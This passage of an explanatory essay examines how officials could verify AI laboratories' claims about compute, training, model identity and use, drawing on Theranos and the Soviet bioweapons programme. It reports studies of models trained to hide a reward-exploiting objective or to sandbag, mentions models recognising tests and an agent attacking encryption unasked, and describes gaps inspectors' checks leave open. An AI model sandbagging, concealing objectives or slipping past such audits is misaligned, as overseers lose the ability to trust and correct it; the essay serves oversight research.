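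The repeated training in step 3 never gives exactly the same weights. Chips add up numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences accumulate. In a test described in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same random seed gave the same results for two steps and diverged from the third. The inspector therefore has to accept an approximate match, judged by

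error = distance between the new result and the declared snapshot ÷ average distance the weights moved in that stretch.

A small error suggests the record is genuine, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a false data set that differs from the true one in only a few items. They experimented mostly on small models such as GPT-2. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates proofs of training as needing research and development. Accurate records of the main run also would not reveal whether the laboratory had secretly fine-tuned a copy of the finished model for code-breaking.

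### How many records to check

An inspector can't repeat a whole training run or read every log, but a random sample may be enough. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1% of the records are false and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is nearly the same whether the laboratory has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. Rarer falsehoods require more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance if 0.1% of the records were false.

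The laboratory must hand over the hashes of all its records before it learns which ones the inspector will choose. Otherwise, it could correct only those. The formula also covers only the records that the laboratory has declared, so an inspector cannot use sampling to find a training run that has no records.

Cankaya and colleagues propose making the records more complete by putting a device on every cable into and out of a data center. The devices would send an official a hash of all the data that passed through, while the laboratory kept the data itself. The official could later demand the data behind any hash, and the laboratory would face consequences if it could not produce it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The data center would also need to be guarded so that nobody could add an unmonitored cable.

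With such devices in place, the mathematicians' conversations with the model would leave hashes, because the questions and answers travel between the office and the data center, so the mathematicians could not safely delete their transcripts. But the official would have to pick one of those few transcripts out of billions and recognise it as code-breaking.

### Which model is which

Hashes can also identify a model. If CAISI kept the hash of the weights it tested in May, it could check in October whether a file at the laboratory was the same model. This check is almost impossible to fool, but the hash will change if an engineer alters a single weight or stores the weights in a more compact format, even though the model behaves in nearly the same way. A match shows that the laboratory has the file, but its staff may be using another one.

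To find out which model is answering, an inspector can ask the tested model and the one in use the same questions and compare the answers. The inspector has to compare the statistics of many answers, because even the same model doesn't always give identical ones. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model, with the same question and random seed, can answer differently on different types of chip. In one experiment in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input agreed completely in only 16 of 20 cases. Such a comparison would easily distinguish two unrelated models, but it might not distinguish a model from a copy with a little extra training, which might be what the inspector is looking for.

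*Seal, Then Sample* describes a more rigorous method. The laboratory first commits to a set of weights, then proves mathematically, for sampled parts of the calculation, that those weights produced a particular answer. For a model of 70 billion parameters, an ordinary processor could check the proof in 46 seconds without access to the weights. But the laboratory needed about 13.9 hours to produce the answer and its proof, so the method is suitable for occasional spot checks but far too slow for a busy service.

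### What a model can do

A tester who sees a model break a code knows that it can. If the model fails, it may be too weak, the tester may have prompted it poorly, or it may be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. What the tester can learn from a failure depends a lot on their access to the model.

The simplest form of access is an interface through which a tester can ask the model questions and read its answers. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that outside evaluators generally get no more than this. A tester who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity and train it further. A tester who has the training data can look there for the source of odd behaviour.

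What investigators find can depend heavily on their access to a model. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with the weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could use the model only through an interface, did not.

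This result is encouraging for investigators who can get full access, though one model and four teams are a small sample. The teams also examined only a model with a hidden problem, so the experiment could not measure how often they would report a problem in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that did include innocent models, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute with colleagues at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones. In the first round, the investigators could question the models and examine their internal activity, but not train them. After 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming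 models and accused all three innocent ones.

In the second round they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct example of the task restored both underperforming models to their full ability. But it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

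For many officials this would be good enough, since the NSA may care more about what a model can do than about why it did badly before. But the training worked only when the example came from the same kind of task. An official could show the imaginary laboratory's model how to carry out a known attack on encryption, but could hardly provide an example of an attack that only the laboratory had discovered. The result also may not hold for other models. Both underperforming models came from the same original, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may recover more easily than models that start underperforming on their own.

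Tests of ability can also help check other claims, such as claims about how a model was trained. Scher suggests looking for models that perform better than their declared training would explain. An unexpected jump in a model's mathematical ability would give officials a good reason to ask for the training records.

### Putting the checks together

None of these checks is reliable enough alone, so the main proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers that should fail for different reasons:

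- security features inside the chips;
- devices that record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence work.

The last three need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a laboratory whose staff were determined to keep a secret. The first three could provide stronger evidence, but a determined laboratory could probably get around them until researchers solve many technical problems. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover the code-breaking, which is too small.

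*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. In the proposed design, a laboratory's computers produce hashes of everything they do. The laboratory later takes the data to a neutral data center that both sides have inspected. Software there checks that the data matches the hashes and that the work obeyed the rules. Only the result leaves the center, so officials can check the work without seeing the model or revealing their tests to the laboratory.

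Part of this is already possible with confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden while proving which program processed it. OpenMined, a non-profit, demonstrated such an exchange with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Harack thinks this is probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because a major power might be able to break it. It would probably not be secure enough for a new method of breaking encryption, which would count as a state secret.

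Most of these schemes are designed for rival countries that cannot search each other's offices. An American official overseeing an American laboratory has an easier task in one respect, because they may be able to subpoena its records and the law punishes anyone who falsifies them. A cheap technical check that catches most lies may then be enough to deter them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits into four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

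| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; an interface and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, sample logs, computing records, interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
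| 3. High | Years; all models, detailed logs, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits | Even fairly small hidden training runs and other jobs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor would need level 3 to confirm that the imaginary laboratory had only one large training run. Only level 4 aims to find something as small as the code-breaking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if people soon invested heavily in the methods. The 2027 estimate looks optimistic for level 4, given that Kimpson was still testing a power sensor on a single chip in November 2026.

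Rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for high-level audits of perhaps two or three laboratories.

### What an official could check at the end of 2026

| Claim | Best evidence | Confidence | Still undeveloped |
|---|---|---|---|
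| How much computing the laboratory used | Chip inventory, invoices, power records, scheduling logs | High for declared chips; low for exactly how much work they did | Better estimates of utilisation; power detectors proven in real data centers |
| What it trained | Snapshots with dated hashes, training data, partial re-running | Moderate for a declared run with complete records | Methods that withstand determined cheating on the largest models |
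| Which model is which | Hashes of weights, comparison of many answers | Very high for an unchanged file; moderate for a model in use | Fast proof of which weights produced an answer |
| What a model can do | Tests with access to the weights and permission to train | High for abilities it has shown; low that it has no others | Reliable detection of sandbagging |
| What the laboratory uses a model for | Random samples of transcripts, checked against hashes | Moderate for common uses; very low for rare ones | Devices that record all traffic; software that recognises forbidden work |

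## Why can inspectors be misled?

Suppose the imaginary laboratory's research director tells an official that nobody there does code-breaking research. She may be lying about the three mathematicians, she may not know what they are doing, or she may think of their work as something else, such as checking that the company's own encryption is safe. An official who wanted to test her answer would face four difficulties. Two well-documented deceptions, by the blood-testing company Theranos and by the Soviet biological weapons programme, make it easier to judge how serious these difficulties are.

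### Four difficulties

A laboratory can't prove that it is doing nothing else by showing inspectors the work it does. This matters more when the laboratory's claim is broader. In March 1994 Russian inspectors visited Evans Medical, a drug company in Liverpool that they suspected of making anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. According to David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visit, the company dealt comfortably with the inspectors' requests and showed that it had never done banned work there (Kelly 2002, in *Verification Yearbook 2002*). But Evans had to account for only one site, and for an activity that needs special equipment. The research director's claim is broader because it covers everyone at the laboratory, wherever they work, and an activity that needs only a computer.

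The same research can serve defence or attack. Cryptographers attack codes to find out whether they are safe, and a transcript of such an attack looks much the same whether its author wants to warn the public or read people's private messages. An official has to infer the purpose from evidence such as who paid for the work, who received the results and whether anyone tried to repair the weakness. This is a problem only if the rule depends on purpose. Requiring all research on breaking encryption to be registered would avoid it, but would also cover a lot of harmless security testing.

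Most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from the developers themselves, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. The laboratory usually chooses what to show inspectors and knows far more than they do, so it can mislead them even with genuine material. For example, the first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR were apparently genuine but left out most of the relevant activity.

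Finally, sincere researchers may not know what their systems are doing. In June 2026 an Anthropic manager could have told an inspector in good faith that the company's models had never broken into anybody's systems, because Anthropic had not yet found the break-ins that began in April. An agent at the imaginary laboratory might likewise attack encryption that blocked its task, although nobody had asked it to. Interviews would not reveal this, but a search of the transcripts might. Tests are an imperfect substitute because, Scher warns, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

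### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machine could run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In 2011 she met General James Mattis, who led the US military's Central Command. He wanted to try the machine on the battlefield.

Lieutenant Colonel David Shoemaker, who advised the military on medical regulation, met with Theranos twice and had doubts about its plan for getting its machine past regulators. In the summer of 2012 he consulted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where an official replied that "bottom line, Theranos is not FDA compliant". *Defense Secretary Mattis Has Some Questions To Answer About A Company* (Szoldra, 2018) quotes the emails. Holmes then complained to Mattis that Shoemaker had spread "blatantly false information", and asked him to help correct it with the regulators.

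Mattis forwarded her complaint and asked colleagues "how do we overcome this new obstacle", though he also wrote that he had been trying to get the device tested "legally and ethically". That August Shoemaker flew to Tampa with an FDA director to explain the problem to Mattis in person. *Pentagon nominee's ties to private firms embody revolving-door culture of Washington* (Lamonthe, Johnson and Kranish, 2017) quotes a summary of the meeting, according to which Mattis was "disappointed" that almost a year had passed since he first told his staff to make it happen.

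This was considerable pressure from a four-star general on a lieutenant colonel. But the emails don't show that Mattis overruled him, and the military never used the machine on the battlefield. Central Command did approve a study protocol, which Edlin (2012), a Theranos employee, forwarded to Holmes as *Approved IRB Protocol for Theranos LOE*. Mattis joined the company's board in July 2013, after he retired, according to Fortune (2016).

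Shoemaker found a real problem by asking which rules the company had to meet, but people who went to look at the technology did worse. Theranos invited investors and other important guests to watch its machine test their blood. The machine was running a "null protocol", which only looked like a test, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' equipment, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025). The Edison, the machine Theranos used for patients, never ran more than 12 types of test.

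Official inspectors were also misled at first. Auditors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees American blood-testing laboratories, toured a section full of conventional instruments. Staff in another section, called Normandy, had orders not to enter or leave during the visit. The auditors never saw an Edison, and CMS confirmed to The Verge (2015) that it had not inspected the company's own technology. No federal official examined that technology until the FDA made a surprise inspection in August 2015, almost two years after Theranos began testing the public's blood.

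Employees had known about the problems much earlier. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, testified that she reported Theranos to the authorities because it "had gone to extreme lengths" to hide what was happening there, according to Dark Daily. In October 2015, The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* drew on former employees, internal emails and an employee's complaint accusing the company of failing to report results that cast doubt on the Edison.

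CMS inspected the laboratory unannounced that autumn and winter, and this time looked at the Edison's quality checks. It concluded that the laboratory's failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In a later letter, CMS called the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", which suggests that a complaint partly prompted it. Theranos later cancelled every result it had reported from the Edison. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

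### The Soviet institutes

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans biological weapons. It then built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed such weapons. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that the network employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites.

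Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The West knew little about him and at first treated his account with caution, according to The Guardian (2001). Soviet leaders decided to keep hiding the programme, and even misled one another. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a memo in which the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry gave President Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme.

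Gorbachev nevertheless invited British and American experts to visit. The two sides negotiated for months over which sites they would see, for how long and on what terms, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the experts visited four institutes, all of which Pasechnik had known well:

- At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine rules. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber for explosive tests.
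- At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them.
- In Leningrad, at Pasechnik's own institute, the hosts described test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and special milling machines as salt grinders.
- The fourth institute was at Chekhov, near Moscow.

The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived, but they lacked the time and access to prove their case. They could not examine documents, and the hosts disputed their right to take samples. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later supplied some of the missing evidence. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, so he could confirm that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

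In April 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in a decree. According to The Spectator (1993), Russia later told the United Nations that the research had been done at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, among other places. British and American inspectors made more visits in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never let them into its military sites.

### What carries over to AI

In both cases the inspectors needed insiders. Pasechnik told the experts what to look for, and Kelly considers the defectors' information crucial to the inspectors' conclusions. An AI inspector would probably need similar help, but might wait a long time for it. Biopreparat had an enormous staff, yet it had existed for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. At the imaginary laboratory, only three people know about the code-breaking, which is legal and may not trouble them. However, AI researchers often change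 employers and talk to former colleagues, while a Soviet scientist who wanted to talk had to flee the country.

Disputes over a site's boundaries are also likely. In 1993 Russia defined two of the inspected sites by legal ownership, so inspectors could not fully explore neighbouring buildings owned by other organisations. An AI laboratory that rents most of its computers could similarly argue that a data center is not part of its site because another company owns it.

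Physical evidence is less useful for inspecting AI laboratories. A chamber built for explosive tests is hard to move or explain away, but code-breaking uses the same chips as other computing work. The public could also check Theranos's tests because the company sold them. One patient got a positive HIV result from Theranos and then two negative results from later tests. Outsiders can't make that comparison with an AI laboratory's internal research because they don't receive the results.

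American officials have one large advantage over the visitors to the Soviet institutes in 1991. The Soviet state controlled the institutes, their suppliers and the courts, but an American laboratory's cloud providers are separate companies, and a judge can order them to hand over records even if the laboratory objects.

### Separate interviews

What happened at Koltsovo shows why inspectors should talk to technical staff without their managers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. At an AI laboratory, an inspector could ask several people the same ordinary questions, such as which models they use, what the people at the next desk are working on and which projects have recently stopped. Staff who are hiding something can agree on a story about their own work, but they have less control over what their colleagues say about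 it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests having employees check what their laboratory declares to inspectors. The laboratory puts its declaration, for example of how it divides its computing among projects, on a computer that one of its representatives watches. Each employee sees only the part about their own work and tells the inspector whether it is right. The inspector also takes a hash of the declaration to check that the laboratory makes the same claims elsewhere. Employees can then expose a false declaration without revealing the details of their research.

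This would help if one of the three mathematicians were willing to talk. She would see that the declaration left out her project and could tell the inspector. If all three wanted to keep the secret, they could confirm the declaration. The inspector should also interview enough people that the company can't work out who talked, since legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy.

Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the NSA require them for their own staff. Scher suggests that a laboratory could regularly submit statements that no banned research is under way, signed by five or more employees from different divisions. This is cheap and might make an employee hesitate to sign, but Scher concedes that it would not work against a highly competent adversary.

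### Surprise visits and other people's records

Surprise helped at Theranos, but it is hard when the two sides have to arrange a visit. The inspectors who returned to Russia in 1993 were supposed to give 24 hours' notice, but because travel was difficult, they sometimes announced a Monday visit on the Friday before. The chemical weapons treaty lets a country demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse, but no country has ever used this power.

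An inspector who arrives unannounced at an AI laboratory should get copies of the logs before touring it. The surprise visit would be less useful for exposing the mathematicians, who would look like any other employees at their desks.

Records held by other organisations are often more useful than the laboratory's own, because the laboratory can't edit them. A telephone call would have exposed several of Holmes's lies. She put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on reports that praised her technology, and presented the reports as the companies' own findings. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) explains that Pfizer had not endorsed the conclusions. An investor testified that Holmes and her partner, Ramesh Balwani, had told him Theranos had earned $200 million from the Defense Department. According to Szoldra, the company earned about $300,000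 from three Pentagon contracts.

An official could compare a laboratory's account of its computing with the records of its cloud companies and chip suppliers. If the laboratory claimed to do code-breaking only to help software companies improve their security, the official could ask those companies whether the laboratory had ever warned them. This would be a good test of the laboratory's purpose, but it would not reveal work that the laboratory had told nobody about.

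### Inspectors who understand the research

The joint team of 1991 was the first from Britain and America to inspect for biological weapons. It had at most 15 members, including interpreters and support staff, and little experience of verification. Kelly calls its success remarkable, but writes that a proper follow-up would have needed a broader range of expertise.

AI inspection would face a similar shortage. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, and CAISI has to compete for them with much richer employers. An inspector who had done frontier AI research would know where researchers record failed experiments, and would notice if a model had received a surprising amount of extra training in number theory. An ordinary investigator could miss that extra training even after looking at the same files.

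Experience also brings conflicts of interest. A former employee may still own shares in the laboratory or hope to return to it, and may have similar ties to a competitor. A mixed team would be better than one made up only of AI researchers. Shoemaker was a regulatory specialist, and his questions were more useful than the impressions of many people who watched Theranos's machine at work.

Scher proposes that an AI system could check a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only signs of forbidden work. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the laboratory had given the system all the relevant files and that nobody had tricked it.

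### Trade secrets and rivals

Laboratories reply, reasonably, that many of their restrictions exist to protect trade secrets and security. Scher notes that the secrets behind better AI models are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. An evaluator could remember one and use it years later at another company, perhaps without meaning to. This is a practical concern, because METR examined the internal models of four competing companies for a single report. A foreign spy could also recruit any visitor with access to the weights, or a hacker could impersonate one.

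Inspections can also do political damage. Pfizer was so worried about its secrets that it admitted the Russian inspectors in 1994 only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to harm the company's commercial interests. But the drug industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system under the biological weapons treaty.

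Inspectors can take some precautions with little inconvenience, such as reading sensitive files only on the laboratory's premises and agreeing not to work for a competitor for a year or two afterwards. A government with enough staff could also use separate teams for rival companies. The companies would still bear some risk, because inspectors would remember what they had read.

Inspectors can be misled because an honest restriction and a dishonest one can look identical. Quarantine rules made a good excuse at Obolensk because a plague laboratory may really need them. Inspectors can sensibly ask for another way to answer the same question. An AI laboratory that won't let them read its training code could let a neutral expert read it, or supply a version without the secret parts. A laboratory that refuses every alternative deserves more suspicion than one that refuses a particular request.

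### Asking about code-breaking

If the official at the imaginary laboratory asks, "Do you do code-breaking research?", the director can answer no because she calls the work security testing. It would be better to start by asking, in writing, whether any employee or model has, in the past year and for any purpose, looked for weaknesses in encryption used outside the company. Many honest laboratories would have to answer yes, since they test whether their models can do this. The official could then ask who did the work, what they found and whom they told.

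The director should also state how she found out, including whom she asked and which transcripts her staff searched. This makes an innocent mistake less likely. It also makes a lie riskier, because prosecutors must prove she knew her answer was false, and a precise question leaves her less room to claim she misunderstood it.

If the mathematicians had kept the project from the director, her own inquiries might uncover it. If she knew about it and they were willing to talk, separate interviews would probably uncover it. But if all four agreed to lie, gave the project a dull name and kept their transcripts out of the archive, the official would probably find nothing. The director's false answer would then matter only if one of them later changed their mind, or if somebody outside the laboratory came across the results.
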